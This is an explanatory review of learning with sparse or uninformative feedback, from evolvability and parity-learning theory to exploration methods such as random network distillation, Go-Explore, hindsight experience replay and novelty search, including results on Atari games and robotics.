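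Suppose the best response is +1 only when proteins 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and all combinations of proteins are equally common. The organism keeps a list of required proteins, and a mutation adds one, drops one or swaps one for another. With an empty list it always responds +1, which is right one time in eight, so its performance is 1/8 − 7/8 = −3/4. Adding protein 1 raises this to 1/4, then protein 2 raises it to 3/4 and protein 3 to 1. If a mutation adds the irrelevant protein 4 first, performance still rises, to 0, because the organism responds +1 less often. A later mutation can remove protein 4. Valiant proves that rules of this kind are evolvable when all combinations are equally common. In the proof, every available mutation brings either a measurable gain or none, so selection can separate the two kinds.

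For a *parity* function, by contrast, the right response is +1 if an odd number of the proteins in a hidden subset are present, and −1 otherwise. Suppose an organism has the right subset except for one extra protein. Its response is right when the extra protein is absent and wrong when it is present, which is half the time. Every other wrong subset is also right half the time, so each has a performance of exactly 0 and the search among subsets is a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Valiant shows that parity is not evolvable even if the genes can encode functions of some other form. Parity may seem an unnatural thing for an organism to compute, and Valiant replies that the theory predicts this.

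The experiences contain enough information to find the subset. As Shoshani and Shamir (2025) explain in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, each one amounts to a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a number of them proportional to n is enough to solve for the subset with standard algebra. This method uses each experience separately, which selection can't do because it adds up all of a variant's experiences into one number.

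Vitaly Feldman made this limit exact in a 2008 theorem, which the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) restates. A class of functions is evolvable if and only if a learner can acquire it through *correlational statistical queries*. In each query, the learner chooses a function φ with values between −1 and 1 and receives an estimate of the average of φ(x) × f(x), where f is the function being learned. It never sees an individual example. One direction of the proof is easy because measuring a variant's performance is already a query of this kind. The other direction is harder and requires constructing an evolutionary algorithm that simulates any sequence of these queries.

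The equivalence also shows that selection can do more than a list with single mutations would suggest. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) uses squared error to measure performance and constructs a large family of evolutionary algorithms unlike the few known before. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the equivalence still holds when the ideal function changes slowly.

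Valiant suggests that biological evolution reaches complex mechanisms in stages. The target at each stage is evolvable given what earlier stages have produced and what the environment rewards, so a target that is out of reach at the start may become reachable later. This fits Darwin's account of the eye, which depends on a path of small improvements. The theory does not establish how often suitable intermediate targets occur.

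### Parity and the flat gradient

Gradient descent adjusts all of a neural network's weights (its internal numbers) at once, so it might detect signs of the hidden subset that are too faint for selection. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove that for parity the gradient contains almost no such signs.

Let h(x) be the correct label for input x, either +1 or −1, and let p(x) be the network's output. With squared error, the gradient is the average over all inputs of

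(p(x) − h(x)) × g(x),

where g(x) lists how much the output would change with each weight. The hidden subset affects only the average of h(x) × g(x), the correlation between the right labels and the network's sensitivities. Any two different parity functions have zero correlation with each other, like perpendicular directions in space. An arrow of fixed length can't point strongly in many perpendicular directions at once, and in the same way the squared correlations of g with all the parity functions can add up to no more than the average squared size of g.

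With d inputs there are 2^d possible subsets, so the average share of each is tiny. If G² is an upper limit on the average squared size of g, and Var is the variance of the gradient when the subset is chosen at random, then

Var ≤ G²/2^d.

For 30 inputs, 2^d is about a billion, so the gradients for different subsets typically differ by no more than G/33,000. For 100 inputs, the figure is about G/10^15. The network therefore gets almost the same gradient whichever subset is right. The bound does not depend on the network's design, so adding layers or units does not remove the problem.

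Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues picked a random subset of the inputs and trained a network with one hidden layer to compute that subset's parity. The network was wide enough to represent any parity function. Learning became harder as the number of inputs grew. At around 30 inputs, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

The bound alone does not prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a formal impossibility result by assuming that each gradient has a small arbitrary error, far below a computer's rounding error. The bound is also an average over subsets, so a network suited to one particular subset could still learn it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention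 a recurrent network that learns the parity of all its inputs.

Shoshani and Shamir prove a result for *any* fixed parity function on a large enough subset of the input bits, rather than an average over such functions. Their proof covers a standard kind of network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The weights start at random, and training adds a little random noise at each step. They show that training makes almost no progress unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the network's width, is exponential in the size of the subset. A network with one more hidden unit than the subset has members could represent the function exactly, but at nearly all random settings of the weights, the gradient is so small that the weights change mostly because of the noise.

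This result covers one simple loss function, and its constants are loose. For a thousand training steps, it gives a meaningful guarantee only if the subset has more than about 120 members, so it does not explain why training already stalled at 30 inputs. The result still shows that the difficulty is not only an effect of averaging over targets.

### Progress that the error rate does not show

Parity becomes much easier if only a few inputs matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies *sparse* parity, where the label depends on a small number k of the n inputs. If 3 of 50 inputs matter, there are 19,600 possible subsets instead of 2^50, or about 10^15. By the argument above, the typical difference between gradients is then at most G/140, which is small but large enough to use.

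Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on problems with n inputs, of which k were relevant, for n up to 30 and k up to 4. In nearly every combination of network and problem, at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. This growth is close to the theoretical minimum for learners that work from noisy averages, and far below the exponential time of a search through all subsets.

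The error rate gave almost no sign of this. It typically stayed near 50 per cent for most of the training and then fell abruptly to zero. Two findings suggest that the network was not searching at random for the right subset. A random search is more likely to end on its first try than on any later one, so some runs would finish very early, but Barak and colleagues found no such runs in a million trials. The finishing time also depended heavily on the network's initial weights and much less on which examples it then received, which would be strange if success were a matter of lucky draws.

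They attribute this to a slight difference in gradient between the weights on relevant inputs and those on irrelevant ones. Each step widens the gap between the weights a little, and the predictions improve only once the gap is large. For an idealised network, they prove that the error stays at 49 per cent or more for almost the whole time before learning succeeds. A flat error rate is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped learning. It could also mean that the gradient carries no useful signal, as with parity over a large hidden subset, and the error rate alone does not distinguish the two cases. The number of steps rose faster on larger problems, so the favourable growth rate also has limits.

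Feedback on intermediate results can help with larger subsets. For example, the parity of eight inputs can be computed by taking the parity of each of four pairs, then pairing the results and repeating until one remains. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that writes out these intermediate results. If it receives a reward for each correct step, it can learn the whole procedure in a single large update. If it receives a reward only for the final answer, the gradient again contains little information about the subset. The model has one layer and a built-in restriction on which earlier results each step can use, so part of the solution is in place before training starts.

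### The combination lock

The learner in the parity problems receives the right label for every example, but a reinforcement learner may never see a success. A standard illustration is a combination lock laid out as a row of, say, 20 rooms with two buttons in each. One button opens the door to the next room and the other ends the attempt. The only reward is 1 for getting through the last door.

A learner that presses buttons at random succeeds with probability 1/2^20, so it needs about a million attempts on average. Policy gradient does not help before the first success, because every attempt earns 0. With 10 buttons per room, the average rises to 10^20 attempts.

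A learner that records which rooms it has visited and which buttons it has tried needs far fewer attempts. On each attempt, it follows the known route to the farthest room it has reached and presses a button it has not yet tried there. If that ends the attempt, the other button must be right. The learner therefore fails at most once per room and gets through all 20 rooms within 21 attempts. With 10 buttons per room, it can fail up to nine times in each room, so 181 attempts are enough.

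Both learners face the same sparse reward. The second succeeds because it can see which room it is in, so when it reaches a new room, it can tell that the last button was right. The rooms serve as the display that the 20-switch lock lacked. Practical methods get a similar effect by adding a bonus for situations the learner has rarely visited, or by assuming that each action is good until the learner has tried it.

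Record-keeping stops helping if the rooms look the same after a wrong press as after a right one. The learner then discovers a mistake only when there is no reward behind the last door, and it again has to search blindly among whole sequences of presses. The number of distinct situations also has to be small enough to explore. For a language model, every partial answer is a different situation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 *tokens* (the words and word fragments in which the model writes), there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens. No learner can visit more than a tiny fraction of them, so it needs some other guide to which texts are worth trying.

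### The cost of a rare good answer

For language models, that guide is usually the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning. It has already learned from human text which answers are plausible. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that the computation needed for training depends on how likely the base model is to produce a good answer.

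They measure this with the *coverage coefficient*, the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any answer:

C = max π*(y)/π₀(y),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y and π*(y) is its probability under the best policy. "Best" here takes account of a penalty for moving away from the base model, whose strength is β. Developers often include such a penalty so that training doesn't damage the model's other abilities.

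The coefficient has a simple form when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Let p be the *pass rate*, the probability that one attempt by the base model succeeds. The best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which works out as

C = e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p × e^(1/β)).

The coefficient is always less than both 1/p and e^(1/β), and it is close to the smaller of the two when they are far apart. If the penalty is weak, the coefficient is about 1/p, the average number of attempts the base model needs to get its first success. That is about 1,000 for a pass rate of one in a thousand, and about a trillion for one in a trillion. If the penalty is strong, the coefficient is close to e^(1/β), because even the best policy stays close to the base model and rarely gives the unlikely answer.

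Foster and colleagues count the answers the learner generates separately from the answers it has scored. Common training methods score what they generate and don't seek out unusual answers, so in the worst case both numbers must grow with the coverage coefficient. Methods that deliberately try unfamiliar kinds of answer can need far fewer scores. The number of scores needed then depends mainly on how many features describe an answer, even if the base model almost never produces a good one.

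The main lower bound shows that, on some problems, any algorithm in the framework must generate at least on the order of C answers, up to a ceiling set by the penalty, unless it scores a substantial share of all possible answers. The proof uses a problem with one hidden good answer that the base model rarely gives. The algorithm can sample from the base model until that answer turns up, which takes about C samples. Or it can search for model settings that make the answer likely, but without a clue about where to look, this search is exponential in the number of features.

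Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit while using few scores. It generates many answers but gets a score for one only if its features differ enough from those of the answers already scored. This helps when scores are hard to get, but it does not reduce the number of answers the model has to generate.

The theorem assumes that training can only reweight fixed features of whole answers, and that the algorithm learns about the model by sampling from it. Its conclusion also changes if the learner can explore one token at a time. Suppose a good answer needs 20 particular choices in a row and the base model makes each with probability 1/2. The coverage coefficient is about a million for the whole answer but only 2 for each choice. Foster and colleagues show that, under an additional assumption about the form of the best policy, step-by-step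 exploration can replace the larger number with a quantity based on the smaller one, much as recording the rooms does in the combination lock.

### Easy problems as a route to hard ones

Foster and colleagues' lower bound needs only one prompt. Training usually covers many prompts of varying difficulty, and learning to solve the easy ones may raise the pass rate on the hard ones. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that this happens in a simple task, and that the learner makes almost no progress without easy examples.

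The task uses two separate chains of n points each. The prompt lists the links in any order and names a starting point, and the model has to find the end of the chain containing that point. It writes one point at a time and stops when it writes the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if it stops at the correct end and 0 otherwise. The efficient method is to follow the links one by one. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always give the answer in a single step, so the model has to write out intermediate points.

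This reward is common, since a model that wanders between the chains reaches the correct end about half the time. But once the model jumps to a distant point on either chain, it is equally likely to finish at either end. Nearly every attempt from a faraway starting point includes such a jump, so following links slightly better hardly changes the success rate, while the same improvement directly raises the success rate from a starting point one link from the end. A pass-or-fail reward has the most variance when the success rate is one half, so learning in this task can be very slow even when the reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied is high.

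Let c be the share of training examples that start within some fixed distance of the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that after a training time of order

n²/(c × ε²),

each step the model writes follows the correct link with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds from every starting point, including those farther from the end than any in training. Many inefficient strategies would also earn a high reward, such as wandering back and forth along the right chain, but training leads to the efficient one.

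If every training example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for an exponentially long time. The model's distribution of attempts stays within ε of its initial distribution until at least time ε² × e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n.

The proofs make strong simplifying assumptions:

- The transformer has one layer and leaves out the usual nonlinear step in its attention mechanism, which decides how much weight each part of the prompt gets.
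- Only the attention weights change during training, and they start out treating all points alike.
- The model can write only points, and never the same point twice in a row.
- It already has a slight preference for following links forwards over backwards, along with a real chance of switching chains.
- Training follows the exact average gradient in continuous time, so it has no sampling noise.

The polynomial-time result also requires every training example to be either easy or hard. Ran-Milo and colleagues think only their proof method makes this necessary, because their experiments also succeed with intermediate examples. The same pattern appeared in small experiments that dropped most of the other simplifications.

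They also tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model with about 3 billion parameters. Each problem was a set of arithmetic equations in which some variables depended on others, and the model had to find the value of one variable. The researchers graded the problems by how much reasoning they required. They rewarded the model for correct final answers in the required format and measured its accuracy on level 15 problems.

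| Levels in training | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15, equally mixed | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10, equally mixed | 91.6% |

The model that never trained on the five hardest levels did far better on level 15 than the one that trained only on level 15. The researchers pretrained a second model on worked solutions to simpler problems of the same kind. It reached 43.2 per cent at level 20 after training only on level 20, and 78.7 per cent after training on a mixture of levels up to 17.

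A mixture is also more varied than a single level, which might explain part of the gain. To check this, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared training sets with the same number of levels, share of the hardest problems and training budget. Models trained on the sets with simple examples still did much better. Training on very simple problems alone failed to transfer to the hardest ones. The experiments therefore support mixing in easy problems, but they do not reproduce the near-total failure described by the theorem, because a model that gets 52.9 per cent of the hard problems right has some usable skill. The exponential barrier concerns chains that grow without limit, and a capable base model on 15-level problems may be well short of it.

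### Gaps in the range of difficulty

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, ask how the spacing of difficulty levels affects learning. Their task gives the model a starting state and a list of L operations to apply in the right order. The model can already carry out any single operation, but has to learn which one to use at each step. It earns a reward of 1 only if the final state is correct.

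If all the problems have the same length L, training works in polynomial time up to a critical length set by the model's initial skill. If L is more than twice that critical length, the gradient at the start is exponentially small, at most of order d^(−cL) ignoring smaller factors, where d is the number of possible states and c is a positive constant. The model still gets the right answer by luck about once in d attempts, but such a success gives almost no information about which steps were right. Supervised training avoids this barrier because it corrects each step.

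The reason is clearest in their formula for the gradient. Let Δ be the margin between the probability the model gives the correct next state and the probability it gives an unrelated one. Under conditions that keep other mistakes rare, the gradient is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

The factor Δ^L is small when a long chain of steps is unlikely to be correct at every step, and 1 − Δ is small when the model has little left to learn. The table gives the value of this expression for three chain lengths.

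| Margin Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At a margin of 0.5, only the 5-step problems provide a useful signal. Training on them raises the margin, and the 15-step problems then begin to contribute, followed by the 45-step ones. In the full model, the margin is also lower on longer problems because the model spreads its attention over more operations, so long problems initially provide even less signal than the table suggests.

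Huang and colleagues call this progression an *implicit curriculum*, because it goes from easy to hard although the training program draws from all the lengths at random throughout. A *curriculum* ordinarily means a deliberate choice or ordering of problems by difficulty. How smoothly the progression runs depends on the ratio between neighbouring lengths,

R = L(k+1)/L(k),

where L(k) is the kth shortest length in the mixture. If R stays below a fixed limit as the problems get larger, the next length starts to contribute before the current one has stopped, and learning moves steadily upward. If R grows without limit, the current length is almost completely solved, and its gradient nearly gone, before the next one provides any signal. The reward on the next length then stays close to zero for a long time and jumps once the model's steps have become reliable enough. During the plateau, the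 shorter problems continue to improve the model slightly, which resembles the hidden progress in sparse parity.

Compared with the wide-gap case, a bounded ratio shortens the total time by a factor of about d^(B²/(B + R)), where B is the critical length. If B is 6, the exponent is 4 when R is 3 and only 2 when R is 12. The theory gives no single number at which one pattern changes into the other. Even with wide gaps the total time is polynomial in d, so under these assumptions a plateau is long but eventually ends.

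In a small test with 96 states, a model trained only on 5-step problems learned them almost perfectly, while models trained only on 15-step or 45-step problems stayed on a plateau. When the training mixture contained problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps, each length three times the previous one, learning spread from the shorter problems to the longer ones. When it contained only 5-step and 35-step problems, a ratio of 7, reward on the 35-step problems stayed near zero for the whole run.

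The researchers then trained two language models to multiply whole numbers of equal length, with a reward of 1 for the exact product. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each attempt against others on the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt is wrong. With eight attempts per question, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached above 90 per cent accuracy on three-digit and four-digit multiplication within 100 updates. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned from four-digit, five-digit or six-digit problems alone.

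Huang and colleagues tested each model with two mixtures of lengths, one with small gaps between lengths and one with large gaps. The smaller model trained on every length from 3 to 9 digits, or on only 3, 6 and 9. The larger model trained on 4, 6 and 10 digits, or on 4, 10 and 18. With small gaps, accuracy rose on one length after another, and the models made real progress on the longest. With large gaps, accuracy plateaued for a long time before the next length improved, and it stayed at zero on the longest throughout.

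The largest ratio between neighbouring lengths was 5/3 in the small-gap mixtures, while the large-gap mixtures had ratios of 2 and 2.5. The small-scale test had progressed smoothly at a ratio of 3, so these ratios do not transfer directly between tasks. One likely reason is that the work in long multiplication grows faster than the number of digits. Going from three digits to six raises the number of single-digit products from 9 to 36. The larger model's two mixtures also had different longest lengths, 10 and 18 digits, so its failure at 18 digits may come partly from the difficulty of multiplying numbers that long.

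Huang and colleagues also make strong assumptions. Their transformer has one attention layer, followed by a fixed network that already performs single operations almost perfectly. Training changes only the attention, which starts uniform, and follows the exact average gradient. The operations come from a mathematical group in which order matters and wrong steps almost never lead to the right final state. Only length makes a problem harder. The researchers acknowledge that hard problems in practice may also require rare skills that the easy ones never use, or may involve planning and search.

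How much a gap in difficulty between easy and hard problems matters depends on how far both require the same skill. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a model can learn fast from a mixture of easy and hard examples with nothing in between, whereas in Huang and colleagues' theory a wide gap causes a long plateau. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain task, every prompt lists both chains in full and the correct move is always to follow the next link, so a model that has learned to do this near the end of a chain can do it anywhere. In Huang and colleagues' task, a longer list of operations makes it harder to pick out the right one, and skill on short lists carries over only partly.

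## Experiments in simulated evolution, games and robotics

Since the 1980s, researchers have built or found tasks where standard learners fail because they get too little feedback, and then looked for methods that succeed. These experiments test working learners without the simplifying assumptions that the proofs need.

### Evolution with and without learning

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the evolution of organisms that each had a small neural network with 20 possible connections. An organism gained a reproductive advantage only if all 20 were correctly present or absent, which was true of just one of the 2^20 possible wirings.

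A separate gene controlled each connection and came in three forms. Form 1 made the connection present, form 0 made it absent, and form "?" left a switch that the organism could set during its life. The organism learned by trying random settings of all its switches. If a setting completed the right wiring, the organism kept it. Offspring inherited the genes, including the question marks, but not the settings their parents had learned.

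Suppose an organism gets 1,000 learning trials, has k switches, and all its other genes are right. Each trial then succeeds with probability 1/2^k, which gives these chances of success in a lifetime:

| Switches left to learning | Chance of finding the right wiring |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 5 | Almost 100% |

Ten correct genes give an organism no advantage without learning, but they raise its chance of success from 0.1 to 62 per cent if its other 10 genes are switches that it can set by learning. A single wrong fixed gene still reduces the chance to zero. In a later commentary on the simulation, Houghton describes learning as giving value to a partial and otherwise useless subset of the required genes. Selection to replace the last few switches with correct genes is weak, because an organism with only a few switches almost always learns the correct settings.

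In the simulation, evolution with learning found the right wiring after producing far fewer than 2^20 organisms. Evolution without learning never solved the problem, partly because a perfect organism that mated with a different one usually passed on a broken set of genes. It had less than one perfect offspring on average, so the perfect set of genes would have died out even if it had arisen by chance.

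Each learning trial still tests only one wiring, so learning does not get around the no-free-lunch result for needle-in-a-haystack problems. But a trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism, and once some organisms succeed, selection can favour those that are closer to the right wiring. The organism also has to recognise the right wiring, and Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability would have to evolve first. They deliberately chose an extreme case, and they say the effect is of little interest if fitness in nature already rises gradually.

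### Montezuma's Revenge

In the 2010s, Atari video games became a standard test for deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks on rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a building full of traps, collects keys and opens doors. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

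The first neural networks that played many other Atari games well could not reliably get out of the first room. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that even a random player leaves that room once every few million steps, so exploration was not the only problem. Later systems without any special exploration method reliably scored about 2,500 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human, and then stopped improving. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that such systems did not finish the first level even with up to 22 billion frames of play, which is more than ten years at 60 frames per second.

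*Pitfall!* is harder still, with 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms and small penalties for many actions. Standard learners found the penalties first and learned to stand still or pace near the start, scoring zero. This feedback is deceptive because an agent has to take penalties on the way to the treasure.

### Exploration bonuses

Adding a bonus to the game's reward when the learner reaches unfamiliar situations can help. The learner receives this bonus at each step, and it shrinks as a situation becomes more familiar. If there are few enough situations to count visits to each one, the bonus can be 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current situation, so it is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Screen images rarely repeat exactly, so games need another measure of familiarity.

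Burda and colleagues use *random network distillation*, which works as follows:

1. Create a neural network with random weights and never train it. It turns each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers.
2. Train a second network to predict those numbers, using the screens the player has visited.
3. Use the second network's error as the bonus. The error is small for familiar screens and large for new ones.
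4. Train the player to maximise the game's reward and the bonus together.

A more obvious bonus, the error in predicting the next screen, rewards anything random. A learner given this bonus would watch television static forever, because it could never predict the picture. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The test setup sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so a player standing in a doorway could not tell which room it would be in next. The player trained on next-screen errors went back and forth between two rooms and scored 400. The random network always gives the same numbers for the same screen, so the error in predicting them does fall with practice.

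With random network distillation, the average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without an exploration bonus. On *Venture*, another game with rare rewards, the average was 1,859 with the bonus and 0 without it. The bonus did not help on *Pitfall!*, where the player scored −3. Trained without the game's own reward, the player still found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It also earned points by collecting the keys it needed to reach new places.

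The novelty bonus, a proxy for progress, encouraged short detours better than long plans. To finish the first level, a player has to save two keys for the last doors instead of opening nearer doors for immediate points. The bonus for saving keys was too small, so the player saved them only rarely and by accident. Once it had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, probably because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience and so earned the bonus without any progress.

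### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two reasons why bonuses fail. In *detachment*, a learner half explores one corridor and then switches to another. It has already used up the bonus along the first corridor, so nothing draws it back to the unexplored part. In *derailment*, the random actions that learners usually mix into their play to explore can prevent them from reaching the places worth exploring. If a route needs 200 exact moves and 5 per cent of moves are random and fatal, only about one attempt in 28,500 gets to the end.

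Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. Shrink each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with a few levels of brightness. Treat all screens that give the same small image as one *cell*.
2. Keep an archive of every cell reached so far, with the route to it, the score and a saved copy of the game at that point.
3. Choose a cell, with a preference for those that seem promising, such as rarely visited ones.
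4. Load the saved game.
5. Take random actions for 100 steps, usually repeating the previous action.
6. Add any new cells to the archive. If a route to a known cell has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps, replace the old route.

This phase uses no neural network. Like the record-keeping learner in the combination lock, it never has to rediscover a route. But it produces only a fixed list of actions, which fails if the game varies at all. A second phase therefore trains a policy with Salimans and Chen's *backward algorithm*. The learner starts near the end of a successful route, a few steps from the reward. When it can match the route's score from there, training moves the starting point a little earlier, and this repeats until the learner starts from the beginning. Random disturbances during this phase make the policy more robust.

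The search finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs. The trained policies averaged 43,763 points, compared with about 11,500 for the best bonus methods at the time and 34,900 for human experts. In 51 of the 57 successful runs, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that makes treasure keep appearing in the last room. The researchers excluded those routes from training.

Go-Explore's search loaded saved states in a version of the game without randomness, while earlier methods had to play from the beginning each time and cope with randomness throughout training. Researchers debated whether the comparison was fair. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that in many applications only the finished policy has to cope with randomness, and that engineers usually train robots in simulators. They agreed that an animal, or a robot that has to learn in the real world, cannot return to saved states, and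 they limited their claims to problems that allow training in a simulator.

A follow-up, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), tested a version that loads no saved games. It trains a policy to travel back to a chosen cell, and it averaged 97,728 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall!*, so resets are not essential to the idea. But this version relied on another form of help, because people had designed its cells around the player's room, position and keys.

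The same work included a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, for a single reward at the end. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, got no rewards in a billion frames. A bonus method with the same hand-designed cells also got none. Go-Explore's search reliably found successes in a fiftieth as many frames, and the trained policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

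### The same games in 2026

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) has the best results among methods that use resets but no map of the game. Several groups of players take random actions in parallel. Whenever a player loses a life, the program replaces it with a copy of the group's best surviving player, the one with the highest score or, in a tie, the one in the least familiar situation. The program measures familiarity by the error from random network distillation. If all the players in a group fail, they go back to earlier saved points. After the search, the backward algorithm trains a policy, as in Go-Explore. Without the familiarity measure, the search failed on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

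The table compares average scores. "Hand-built cells" means that people told the search which features of the game to track.

| Method | Loads saved games | Hand-built cells | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| PPO, no bonus (2018) | No | No | 2,497 | 0 |
| Random network distillation (2018) | No | No | 8,152 | −3 |
| BYOL-Hindsight, a newer bonus (2023) | No | No | about 14,500 | about 16,200 |
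| Go-Explore (2020) | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with a return policy (2020) | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) | Yes | No | 196,312 | 101,972 |

The highest possible score on *Pitfall!* is about 112,000, so the game is close to solved when resets are allowed. But Mhammedi and Cohan's search was helped by treating any penalty as a failure and by running with the game's timer switched off.

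Progress without resets has been slower. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most bonus methods still fail to score on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The paper's method, which rewards improvement in prediction, made progress within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

Wayfarer, from *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), is the best learner that plays a single copy of the game from start to finish. It teaches itself reusable skills, such as crossing a room and climbing down a ladder, by rewarding movement between parts of the game that are hard to travel between. It then chooses among these skills as if each were a single action. In *Private Eye*, picking up an important item takes about 600 correct decisions in a row, and one skill could do it after 6 per cent of the training. Over ten hard games, Wayfarer's median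 score was 69 per cent of the way from random play to human level. Neither Wayfarer nor any learner it was compared with scored above zero on *Pitfall!*.

Learners that start with general knowledge may need far less exploration. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, a language model, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in a set of unfamiliar games. This does not show that the model learns well from repeated feedback. Epoch AI gave three earlier models the rulebook of the card game *Earthborne Rangers* and had them play it up to 30 times, taking notes. Their scores did not improve with practice and stayed far below an expert's.

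### Learning from failures in hindsight

A learner can also learn more from its failures. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The learner sees the row and a random target row, and each move flips one bit. It loses 1 point for every step until the rows match. The solution is to flip the bits that differ, but the learner has to discover this from the rewards.

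An attempt of n moves passes through at most n + 1 of the 2^n possible rows. An untrained learner therefore succeeds at most once in 585 attempts with 13 bits, and once in 22 trillion with 50. On its own, DQN, a standard method that learns to predict the future reward of each action, could solve the task only up to 13 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that exploration bonuses would not help on long rows because there are too many rows to visit.

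Suppose the learner starts at 0000 with the target 1111 and ends at 0110. It has failed, but the same moves would have succeeded if the target had been 0110. Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt twice, once with the real target and once with the final row as the target and the rewards recalculated to match. At least half of the stored attempts then include a success. The target is one of the network's inputs, so what the network learns about reaching 0110 can help it reach other rows. With this change, DQN easily solved the task for up to 50 bits. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) repeated the experiment with policy gradients. Ordinary training was enough for 8 bits, but hindsight made a clear difference at 16.

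The method needs a goal the learner can see, a way to score any attempt against any goal, and skills that carry over between goals. It would not help with the 20-switch lock, because the right code is hidden.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to the target. Ordinary training failed on all three tasks, and adding a bonus for reaching rarely visited positions brought some progress, but only on sliding. Training with hindsight solved all three almost perfectly, although the arm started half of the lifting attempts already holding the box. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After further training with random errors added to its measurements, it succeeded in all five.

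Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, combine hindsight experience replay with AlphaZero, a method that plans by searching ahead through possible moves. They find that with too few relabelled attempts, the learner has little to learn from, and with too many, it becomes unstable and forgets past experience.

In later work on harder robotics tasks, Mhammedi and Cohan trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to hammer a nail, open a door and move a ball, using only camera images. The policies succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of trials. During the search, the algorithm could load saved states and received one extra reward when the hand first touched the object. The final training used only the reward for completing the task.

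### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the objective from the search altogether. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends. The usual fitness function rewards robots that finish closer to the exit, which favours those that run into a dead end beside it over those that take the long way round. *Novelty search* ignores the exit and rewards robots that behave differently from earlier ones. *NOVELEAT*, a later student project, gives the formula for the novelty of a behaviour x:

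ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where the sum runs over the k most similar behaviours among those already recorded. If behaviour means the place where a robot stops, a robot that stops somewhere new scores high even if it is far from the exit. Robots that keep stopping in the same dead end make it familiar, and it loses its value.

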